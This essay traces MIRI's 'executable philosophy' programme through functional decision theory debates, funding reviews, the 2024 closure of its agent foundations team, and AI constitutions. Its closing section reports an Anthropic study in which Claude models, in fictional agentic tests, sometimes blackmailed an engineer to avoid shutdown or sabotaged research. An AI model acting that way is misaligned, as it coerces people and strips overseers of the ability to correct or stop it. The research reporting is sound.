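Functional decision theory treats your decision as the output of a mathematical function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked out what that function does, so a different output would have led to a different prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, whether you have the lesion doesn't depend on the function's output.

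| Theory | What changes when you imagine choosing differently | Newcomb's problem | The lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whatever your action causes | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential | Whatever your action is evidence of | Take one box | Don't smoke |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the output of your decision function | Take one box | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument that causal decision theorists can accept. A causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding contract to take only one box, if they could sign it before the predictor makes its prediction. But they would refuse to sign a contract not to smoke, because signing wouldn't prevent cancer. So the two problems must differ in a way that matters.

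Most of the theory is easy to program with Pearl's method, which uses arrows to show what depends on what. The program draws an arrow from its decision function to its own action and another to the prediction. It sets the function's output to "one box", follows the arrows, and finds that the closed box is 99% likely to be full. It then sets the output to "both boxes" and finds a 1% chance. Taking one box has the higher average payoff, so the program does that.

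Nobody has a program that draws the arrows, though. Pearl showed how to discover causal arrows from data and experiments, but there is no such method for arrows that start from a mathematical function. A function's output couldn't have been different, so such a program would have to work out what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Every working calculator would presumably show 7337. It is much less clear whether 6288 + 1049 would then be 7338, or whether bridges built using the old answer would stay up.

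Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called "true", which would revise the program's beliefs to fit such a falsehood. They say "it's not clear how to define" this operator, so they assume that someone supplies the finished diagram. They call discovering this diagram perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. The robot Willy's programmers faced the same difficulty when Willy, which was always going to feed the bunny, had to work out what would happen if it greeted the experimenter instead.

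### Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that there is no good model of how to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians often suppose impossible things, but only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes when it actually recommends taking one, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

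Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists have a similar problem. In a deterministic world, a person can take only one action, yet causal decision theorists imagine the person taking others. A 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, rejects the comparison, arguing that a causal decision theorist can imagine a world that began slightly differently and led to another action, without imagining anything mathematically false. That seems right, so functional decision theory has a harder problem than causal decision theory.

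Schwarz also calls some of functional decision theory's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know that nobody will ever blackmail you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. The theory advises you to refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who they predict will refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the advantage in a similar case, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing leads to damage of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay, and mistakenly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, people who would pay lose $1,000 and people who would refuse lose $900 on average. So under their theory, the rational choice is to refuse, even after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer mistakenly targeted more than 0.1% of those who would refuse, the rational choice would be to pay.

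The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box. You are the only person left in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation. Functional decision theory recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks any reasonable theory should tell you to choose the best outcome when you know exactly what each choice will bring.

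A commenter who had seen an early draft replied that we should judge the choice by the odds before anyone enters the room. People who would go left even if they saw a bomb almost never see one, and they pay nothing. People who would go right almost always pay $100. With an error rate of one in 10²⁴, going left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. MacAskill could accept this arithmetic and still ask why it should matter to someone who is looking at the bomb. Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the predictor showed its simulation of you. If the simulation saw no bomb, even a theory that judges policies in advance would recommend the box on the right.

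MacAskill also doubts that the theory settles what to do in the case that motivated it. A predictor might expect you to take one box just because you are Scottish and Scots tend to do that. It wouldn't be running your decision function, so under functional decision theory you should apparently take both boxes. It may also be a matter of interpretation whether two machines run the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator whose answers have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. Whether the two calculators do the same arithmetic depends on whether the minus sign means "positive" or "negative" in that country. He calls the theory "a promissory note" because it lacks an account of what depends on a function.

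The first commenter accepted that it was vague, but said this was partly deliberate, because the name was meant to cover a family of theories. In one of them, updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. This avoids the question of impossible mathematics in single-player games, but the question remains for games with several players and for a machine that is uncertain about mathematics.

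Both sides also claim that their theory does better in practice. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls several of Schwarz's criticisms unfair or wrong. In a discussion under his post, Schwarz agreed that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and by that measure the person who pays the blackmailer does better. He admitted he couldn't prove that this is the right measure. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as at an impasse.

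The case for judging policies in advance is stronger for someone building a machine than for someone looking at a bomb. A programmer has to choose the program before it meets any blackmailers, and will want one that blackmailers leave alone. Schwarz accepts that an engineer can sensibly ask which program to choose, but he would build a machine that follows causal decision theory and either cares about other people or is too proud to give in to threats. MacAskill expects the best program to be much messier than any of the three theories, because it will depend on the machine's surroundings and computing power. Neither answer needs impossible mathematics, though an engineer who followed Schwarz would have to specify the right kind of caring or pride.

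### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's mathematics. It said MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet published. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, reviewed logical induction after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole research agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare their impressions.

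Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was the paper on self-reasoning programs, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

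Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It said that it was uncertain about its own assessment, and that MIRI had been among the first to explain the alignment problem in detail. It also hoped that MIRI's research would improve, since some of the staff were turning to machine learning. That August, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on a new machine learning agenda.

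The review has some weaknesses as a test of MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Open Philanthropy also left out older papers that Christiano might have helped to write, so the reviewers didn't assess the work on FairBot. MIRI had predicted that without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed even if the work was good. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

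Open Philanthropy partly changed its mind in October 2017 and granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a better case that it might prove extremely valuable. Logical induction was the one result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016, and it did most to improve MIRI's reputation a year later. One expert's positive review is limited evidence, though, and it concerned the quality of the mathematics more than its usefulness for training neural networks. The advisers' condition about deep learning looks well chosen now, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

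### When AI can prove the theorems

By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, which makes the mathematical step of Muehlhauser's path much easier. A researcher with an exact conjecture about how two programs will treat each other can now ask an AI for a proof or a counterexample. MIRI's researchers might have saved years if they could have done this with their early ideas about self-modifying AI.

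A proof needs an exact statement to start from, such as the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. Functional decision theory doesn't have one. Nobody can prove a theorem about what would follow if a function had a different output until somebody defines "would follow". An AI could suggest a thousand definitions and work out the consequences of each, but someone would still have to decide which one an agent should use. A proof checker can't make that decision, because it would accept both the proof that two FairBots cooperate and the proof that the reversed programs defect.

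Quick proofs help people choose a definition if they agree on what they want from it. Researchers on logical uncertainty had a list of properties that good reasoning should have, and an AI could quickly check which proposed definitions have those properties and whether any of the properties conflict. The dispute over the bomb is harder because the two sides don't agree on the list. MacAskill would reject any definition that led someone to take the left box, while defenders of functional decision theory would accept such a definition if it led to the best policy.

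## How the stance shaped MIRI, and the 2024 argument that it failed

MIRI regarded most of its open problems as philosophy, but it hired mathematicians to solve them. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* set out its recruitment plan in 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. It wanted "superhero mathematicians", about as good at mathematics as medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. They also had to be altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risks of AI. The institute admitted that there might be almost no such people on Earth, so it planned to train some. Because it thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these qualities to teach, it would look for that first, then train people in rationality and AI risk, and try out the best candidates for three months.

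Skill at philosophy wasn't on the list, except that "unusually rational" people were supposed to avoid philosophical confusions. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky would apparently be the team's only philosophically minded member, and asked how the others would catch his mistakes. The commenter thought the institute shouldn't build the team if it couldn't find a second such person. Another commenter thought that studying mathematics improves people who already have a talent for philosophy, but just turns others into mathematicians.

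These objections match the later warning from Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, that the first step of turning philosophy into mathematics is the harder one. Mathematicians are mostly trained to work on problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

Staff knew they would need people who could do the first step, turning philosophy into mathematics. They gave Claude Shannon's theory of information as an example and said that the field of formal epistemology specialises in this work. But they couldn't find a standard course or textbook on formal epistemology that they would strongly recommend, so they left it off their list of subjects for future researchers.

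In February 2014, MIRI was still advertising for "math researchers" to work on Friendly AI theory (MIRI, 2014). Its research guide explained that the work was mainly mathematics, not the software engineering or machine learning that many readers expected. When MIRI answered questions from the public two years later, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, said that the ideal recruit could formalise parts of a difficult philosophical problem (MIRI, 2016).

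Someone also asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on logical induction, said he would if MIRI's own research was going too slowly, steering the rest of the field towards alignment looked too difficult, and game-changing AI seemed close. MIRI's leaders later gave two of these reasons, slow research and rapid progress in AI, for dropping most of the work he was doing.

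### Deconfusion

By 2018, MIRI called the aim of its research "deconfusion". In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, defined this as roughly learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts of infinite size, and students now learn that you can't subtract infinite sizes like this. Soares could think clearly about infinity at twenty without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can pass this kind of clarity on.

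Dissolving a question, such as that of free will, means explaining why it puzzled us. Deconfusion is broader, because it can also consist of supplying better concepts. Deconfusion is also a looser standard than the compile test. Soares said that machine learning researchers didn't use logical induction or functional decision theory, and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now they could.

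Soares admitted that he was still confused about alignment itself. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, reasons only about a Go board, so nobody expects it to take over the world, however fast its computer is. Reasoning about the real world can't require a correct theory of physics, because hunter-gatherers did it while believing that spirits filled the forest. But Soares couldn't say why their picture of the forest counts as a small representation of reality and a chessboard doesn't. He concluded that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

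Outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher has become less confused. Soares acknowledged that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He also said that a deconfusing result usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to publish. That may be true, but useless remarks can sound obvious too, so outsiders can't recognize a useful result by how obvious it sounds.

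### Research behind closed doors

In the 2018 update, MIRI also announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It had started a second line of research in 2017, to find an alternative to gradient descent, the long series of small automatic adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent leaves developers with a system they don't understand, and MIRI wanted one that would be transparent from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

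This meant MIRI could use programmers as well as mathematicians. It hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and aimed to add ten researchers in 2018 and 2019. It had added two by its 2018 fundraiser.

Soares explained the secrecy partly by saying that MIRI was in a hurry and that writing for outsiders takes time. He also compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his many discoveries about electricity and magnetism over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those discoveries to a few equations.

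MIRI also feared that its discoveries would help people build dangerous AI, and Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show why it was hard to predict which ones would. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". It keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI's researchers had begun to avoid ideas that might be dangerous, and they said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

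A reader of *On MIRI's new research directions* found the policy sensible because it would help researchers focus. Soares expected serious drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty attracting researchers and money. Seven years later, when MIRI (2025) was raising funds, a potential donor complained that it was hard to judge an organisation that had withheld most of its work, and asked for at least a list of projects and their costs.

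The loss of feedback was especially serious for MIRI because it couldn't rely on trial and error or on academic philosophers to find its mistakes. Other alignment researchers might have found some if they had seen the work.

Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for a field working to a deadline. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't help him decide because they had seen so little of the research.

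He was writing about the 2017 research, and MIRI continued its older work on agent foundations. But MIRI later said that it had scaled back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

### Whether MIRI despised experiments

In 2021, an alignment researcher complained on LessWrong that MIRI's attitude was putting people off. Yudkowsky had described most work in the field as fake, pointless or predictable. The researcher had mentored three people who thought they had to learn a lot of advanced mathematics before they could contribute, although they could already think well about alignment. He also believed that MIRI's apparent contempt for experiments was a big reason machine learning researchers hadn't taken alignment seriously. He thought early MIRI's best contributions were informal and philosophical, and that its emphasis on mathematics discouraged more work of that kind.

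A MIRI employee replied that MIRI did not have contempt for experimental work. Yudkowsky thought that everyone's research, including MIRI's, fell far short of what was needed, and he had praised several people outside MIRI. The researcher accepted part of this. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that other people's work had no value, when Yudkowsky meant that it might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer.

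Another researcher then defended the original impression, pointing out that most of what MIRI had published was about logic and decision theory. MIRI had dropped its machine learning agenda, and the people working on it had left. The only other programme that outsiders knew of was secret and involved Haskell programmers. The employee agreed that the impression was understandable.

The complaint is based on personal experience, so we can't tell from it how many people MIRI put off. But MIRI's secrecy clearly made the problem worse. Its staff had been writing experimental software since 2017 and couldn't use it to correct their reputation because nobody outside MIRI had seen it.

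The same argument resumed around the end of 2024, after a theorist wrote that almost all alignment research was trash. One defender of theory argued that many experiments examine AI systems at the wrong level. You could describe everything a calculator does in terms of its transistors, but that would be a bad way to learn arithmetic. Likewise, the activity of a neural network may contain everything about an artificial mind, yet we could study it without learning how to design a mind that wants what we want. A researcher more sympathetic to experiments replied with an example from biology. To understand why children look like their parents, we need to know about noses and eyebrows, but also about genes and how they produce those features.

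The same researcher thought that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs works better, because it is easy to fall for beautiful ideas: "The test is what you can do with the ideas." Yudkowsky demands something similar of philosophers.

### The closure of the agent foundations team

MIRI (2024) has described its history as a series of changes in strategy:

| Period | MIRI's main aim |
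|---|---|
| From 2000 | Build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible |
| From about 2003 | Work out how to make such an AI friendly |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with rationality and existential risk |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, and a good start for the wider alignment field |
| 2017 to 2020 | The new, engineering-heavy research |
| 2021 to 2022 | Look for a better plan |
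| From 2023 | Persuade governments and the public to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI |

MIRI said it made the last change mainly because it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. In late 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning and should use its experience in agent foundations to support regulation.

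In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. AI had progressed rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team for some "stellar work".

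When MIRI (2024) posted the newsletter on LessWrong, some readers were surprised, and one asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development wouldn't support research to do during the pause. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad that it existed. That is a less favourable judgement than the newsletter's, since a long pause would be enough if time were the only problem.

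That August, Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that ended in the closure, and later on looking for money and work. He planned to continue his main project, on when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. This problem arises when an AI considers changing itself and when people decide whether to trust an AI.

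Secret research had left Demski feeling rather burned out. He wrote that the idea at MIRI had always been that "something would happen" if researchers found something good enough, but he never knew exactly what. Soares had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed up the research, but it seemed to Demski that secrecy had slowed it significantly, because researchers got so little feedback.

### Taylor's argument

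Jessica Taylor, who had described the ideal recruit in 2016, had left MIRI by the time it closed the team. In an essay later in 2024, she argued that executable philosophy had failed as a project. She set aside Yudkowsky's failure to build a Friendly AI, a machine that would make things go well forever. She thought nobody should have expected him to succeed, so we can't learn much from his failure.

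Her argument begins with common sense, such as the beliefs that the world is round and that we shouldn't play the lottery. Several formal theories approximate it, including probability theory, Solomonoff induction and expected utility theory, which describes how to choose between gambles. In the Sequences, a long series of essays from 2006 to 2009, Yudkowsky combined these theories into a general account of how to think and act, then used it to argue for particular conclusions, such as the importance of AI alignment.

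Taylor calls the general account a "totalizing (meta-)worldview". It is totalizing because people can apply it to practically any question, and "meta" because it is a way of arriving at a worldview. She thinks people with a technical education could learn it fairly easily, and that it worked well for something so simple.

But the account was incomplete. Suppose you can have $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100, and twice as much money is worth twice as much to you. Under expected utility theory, you should gamble, because 60% of $100 is $60, which is more than $50. You can apply the theory here because you already have a list of the options, outcomes and probabilities. Someone deciding whether to move to another city has no such list, and the theory doesn't include a method for making one.

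Taylor counts this among the gaps in Yudkowsky's account, along with uncertainty about mathematics and the lack of a formal description of human values. MIRI's agent foundations agenda was largely a list of such gaps. If its researchers had filled them, people could have restated any real decision as a computation, even if no computer was fast enough to run it. Taylor thinks that would have been valuable whether or not it led to Friendly AI.

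MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists, including Taylor, to fill the gaps. They made some progress, most notably with logical induction, but she says they didn't come close to finishing. She had thought since about 2017 that the project would probably fail, because of the growing secrecy inside MIRI. Once the team was gone, she considered the agenda "unambiguously a failed project".

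She then asks what we should learn from this. One possibility is that all such systems fail, which is roughly the view of David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. Chapman values formal methods but thinks people also need "meta-rationality", the skill of working out how a formal system relates to the situation someone is using it in. This includes asking what they want it for, what is going on between the people involved, and which other systems might work better. The woman who may move to another city has to use this skill before expected utility theory can help her. For example, she might realise that she could ask to work remotely, or that she really wants to get away from her boss.

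Chapman doesn't think meta-rationality can be formalised the way rationality can. If he is right, Yudkowsky's account could never have been complete. Human thought might still be computable, as Yudkowsky assumes, because a program for it could exist even if nobody could write it.

It is also possible that Yudkowsky's starting point was mostly correct but that recruiting technically gifted people was the wrong way to finish the work. Taylor finds that few people act as if they believe this. The clearest exception she names is Orthogonal, which does agent foundations research.

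Or the starting point may have been wrong, in which case somebody needs to find a different one, and Taylor isn't optimistic that this will happen soon. When Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, many technically educated people already trusted probability theory and utility theory, and a leading AI textbook taught both. She doesn't see enough equally credible ideas today to build a new system from. Some might come from people trying to understand deep learning, or from reading old philosophers such as Kant.

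Taylor treats the failure as some evidence for Chapman's view, but not proof. She accepts that people now have to rely on the informal skills he describes, but does not accept that they always will. She also does not say that probability theory or reductionism is false. Her three possibilities are similar to the explanations Soares left open in 2020 for the failure of a different MIRI project. Neither Taylor nor Soares had the evidence to choose between their explanations.

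### How much the failure proves

The first commenter on LessWrong replied that about ten people working for about ten years can't reliably do groundbreaking philosophy. They thought MIRI had done far better than anyone should have expected, especially since poor health had kept its natural leader from managing the team.

MIRI's failure is strong evidence for Chapman's view only if MIRI was likely to succeed in the first place, and few people would have said that it was. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that nobody can complete a system like Yudkowsky's. If the task is possible, suppose a team like MIRI's would have had a 10% chance of completing it in time. The team's failure should then raise the probability that the task is impossible to only about 53%, because we expected a failure either way. If the team would have had an 80% chance, the probability should rise to 83%.

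MIRI's history makes the test look even weaker, because agent foundations was its main research priority for only about four years, from 2013 until the new research began in 2017, although a smaller effort continued until 2024. Another commenter pointed out that the attempt to reduce the world to mathematics is at least as old as Turing's work, and arguably as old as ancient Greek atomism. It would be odd to declare the whole attempt a failure because one institute didn't finish it in a decade.

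One commenter objected instead that MIRI had set out to build Friendly AI, not to solve philosophy, and had studied philosophical problems only when they got in the way. The commenter admired Yudkowsky's treatment of free will, and thought nobody could call the method a failure if MIRI had never applied it systematically to philosophy.

Taylor agreed that "solving philosophy" was never the slogan. But she said that MIRI's research topics, such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, were philosophical problems, and asked how anyone could build a Friendly AI without solving many more. Her argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky offered the method on his 2016 page for most philosophical issues worth pursuing. Still, the method's success with free will shows that it has been more useful for explaining a confusion than for designing a mind, which is what MIRI needed it to do.

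A third commenter thought Taylor had missed Yudkowsky's main point, that nobody will be able to build an aligned AI without turning the relevant philosophy into ideas that a computer can run. That could be true even if everyone who tried to do the work had failed, in which case the closure of the team would be bad news about alignment but no evidence against Yudkowsky. The commenter did think that another hope from the Sequences had largely failed, namely that people could quickly learn to be far more rational than the cleverest people who hadn't studied these ideas.

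If this reply is right, alignment may still need executable philosophy. But Yudkowsky also asked for a method that gives adequate answers within years or decades, and MIRI's leaders concluded that agent foundations probably wouldn't do that. So the closure counts against the second sense of "executable", at least for the hardest problems and a team of that size.

The most specific diagnosis came from a commenter who thought most of the philosophical premises were correct. On this view, MIRI underestimated how hard it is to draw conclusions from premises without experimental results. Its researchers described ideal reasoners with enormous computing power and never found a way to scale them down. The commenter also thought Friendly AI mostly didn't need philosophical progress, so the lack of progress was no reason to despair of Friendly AI.

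Logical induction, with its impractical algorithm, fits this diagnosis well. Shannon's exact solution to chess was impractical too, but later programmers could try rough scoring rules and see which ones won games. MIRI had no comparable way to improve a rough theory of good reasoning. The diagnosis fits MIRI's later research less well. From 2017, MIRI wrote software and looked for practical methods, but Soares still judged that the work had largely failed.

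Some readers blamed a deeper assumption, that people who become very good at learning about one part of the world will easily understand the rest. One argued that the world is too varied for this, and another said that mastering the hula hoop doesn't enable you to run a hedge fund. A defender of Yudkowsky's approach replied that a general way of learning from evidence still helps in a field like farming, because anyone can watch farmers, read about their methods and try them out. The reply is correct, but it supports the commenter who said that MIRI relied too little on evidence.

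### Where the research went

Several former members of MIRI's team had no new institution at first. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied for grants on their behalf, but AFFINE received relatively little money. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the team's closure, but after talking to the team he decided they would be better off in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work.

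MIRI never completely stopped doing technical research, though a former employee has described such research as a much smaller part of its work than it used to be. Researchers elsewhere have also moved away from the approach that Taylor criticised. One of them disputed that agent foundations mostly means reasoning about idealised superintelligent machines, and said most people in the field don't work that way.

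The closest successor to MIRI's team is at Resolution, an organisation that wants to automate alignment research. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the first members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue "in the spirit of" the old team, and their first projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen thinks curiosity is important as well as concern about extinction, because people without curiosity tend to drift away from the most confusing problems. The team plans to recruit experienced researchers first and junior ones later.

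Resolution's team hopes AI will speed up its work, which MIRI's researchers couldn't count on when they started. Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He also worried that an organisation automating alignment research might end up making AI more capable in general, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid this.

Other theorists have formed new groups too. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent, a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a start-up that works on alignment theory. The founders believe "alignment is not on track" and plan to work on several neglected ideas at once, looking for methods that would give people more confidence that superintelligent AI is safe.

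Gillen agrees with MIRI about the deadline. He thinks that his team's research, like most AI safety work, probably won't be very useful if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and that delaying the race is generally more important.

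## AI systems that learn concepts nobody has defined

While MIRI was looking for definitions, other researchers were building machines that apply concepts without them. They train a neural network on examples until its answers are good enough, and nobody can find a definition in the numbers inside it. This is a bigger problem for executable philosophy than any of the academic objections, because a computer can apply a concept before anyone has analysed it.

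Chess is again the simplest case. Claude Shannon chose to subtract half a point for an isolated pawn. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and a network of random numbers. The network takes a position and predicts the result, from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. The program played millions of games against itself, and the training procedure moved its predictions towards the actual results. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.2, the player goes on to win, and the procedure moves the rating a tenth of the way to 1. The new rating is 0.28. The ratings of similar positions usually rise a little too, because the same numbers in the network produce every rating.

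AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-written scoring rules, and lost none. Stockfish's developers added a learned network in 2020 and dropped the hand-written rules in 2024.

Yudkowsky's defenders can accept all this, because AlphaZero's programmers did have a definition. They gave the training procedure an exact test for who had won, and the network learned a fast approximation to a concept Shannon had already defined.

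Language models are a more awkward case for proponents of executable philosophy. Developers train these models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further on good answers and on ratings of the models' own answers. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how they use words like "honest". If a man who bought a car yesterday tells a buyer that he has never had any trouble with it, a current model can easily explain why his statement is true but misleading. Muehlhauser thought nobody could program a confused concept, but developers can now give a model one in English, and the model will act on it somehow.

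### Constitutions and the Model Spec

AI companies have started to write down the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier constitution focused on explicit principles, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), but the new one gives more weight to judging each situation. Amanda Askell told Axios that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, can be a way of caring for a person. Claude can already use the word "harsh" even though a programmer couldn't turn it into code.

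The constitution's lead authors, Askell and Joe Carlsmith, both have doctorates in philosophy. (Several Claude models are also listed as authors.) One of the leading AI companies therefore gave this job to people trained in academic philosophy, which Yudkowsky advised AI builders not to rely on.

In his essay on AI and philosophy, Carlsmith describes a method familiar to academic philosophers. They propose an analysis of a concept, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", and test it on unusual cases. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. Philosophers then revise the analysis, or sometimes the intuition, until the two agree. Carlsmith compares our intuitions about familiar cases to training data, and the unusual cases to situations that the training didn't cover. If he is right,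 this method addresses the same problem as AI training, though two philosophers who use it may reach different conclusions.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version sets out five values, under which a model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's control over their own lives, and care about them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI regards faithfulness as the foundation and is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

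The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that OpenAI's values are still "deontological principles and rules of action", while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows the right rules, and virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. On this reading, neither company has asked its model to maximise a quantity such as welfare, so neither has had to choose between total and average welfare.

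OpenAI has also tried to avoid settling moral questions for everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October update, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says that training models to disobey instructions it considered bad for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

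In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in that OpenAI asks its model, GPT, to consider how users might respond if they had more information or thought for longer. GPT can point out, for example, that somebody might later regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If Fred asks for box A and GPT has information that the diamond is in box B, GPT should tell him so, whereas an AI running Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal might give him box B. OpenAI therefore doesn't need a complete procedure for extrapolating Fred's wishes, because Fred can ignore GPT if it predicts them badly.

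This works only while someone like Fred is there to ask. An agent that works alone for hours has to act on its own reading of the instructions, and the five values often conflict. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. If every lie in a set of examples is also cruel, a model could learn to avoid cruelty but still tell kind lies, and nobody could tell from those examples.

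### Teaching reasons and teaching behaviour

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence on whether models learn values from such material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with fictional scenarios in which Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the scenarios gave it tools and a job to do. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

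They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different material and repeated the tests. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

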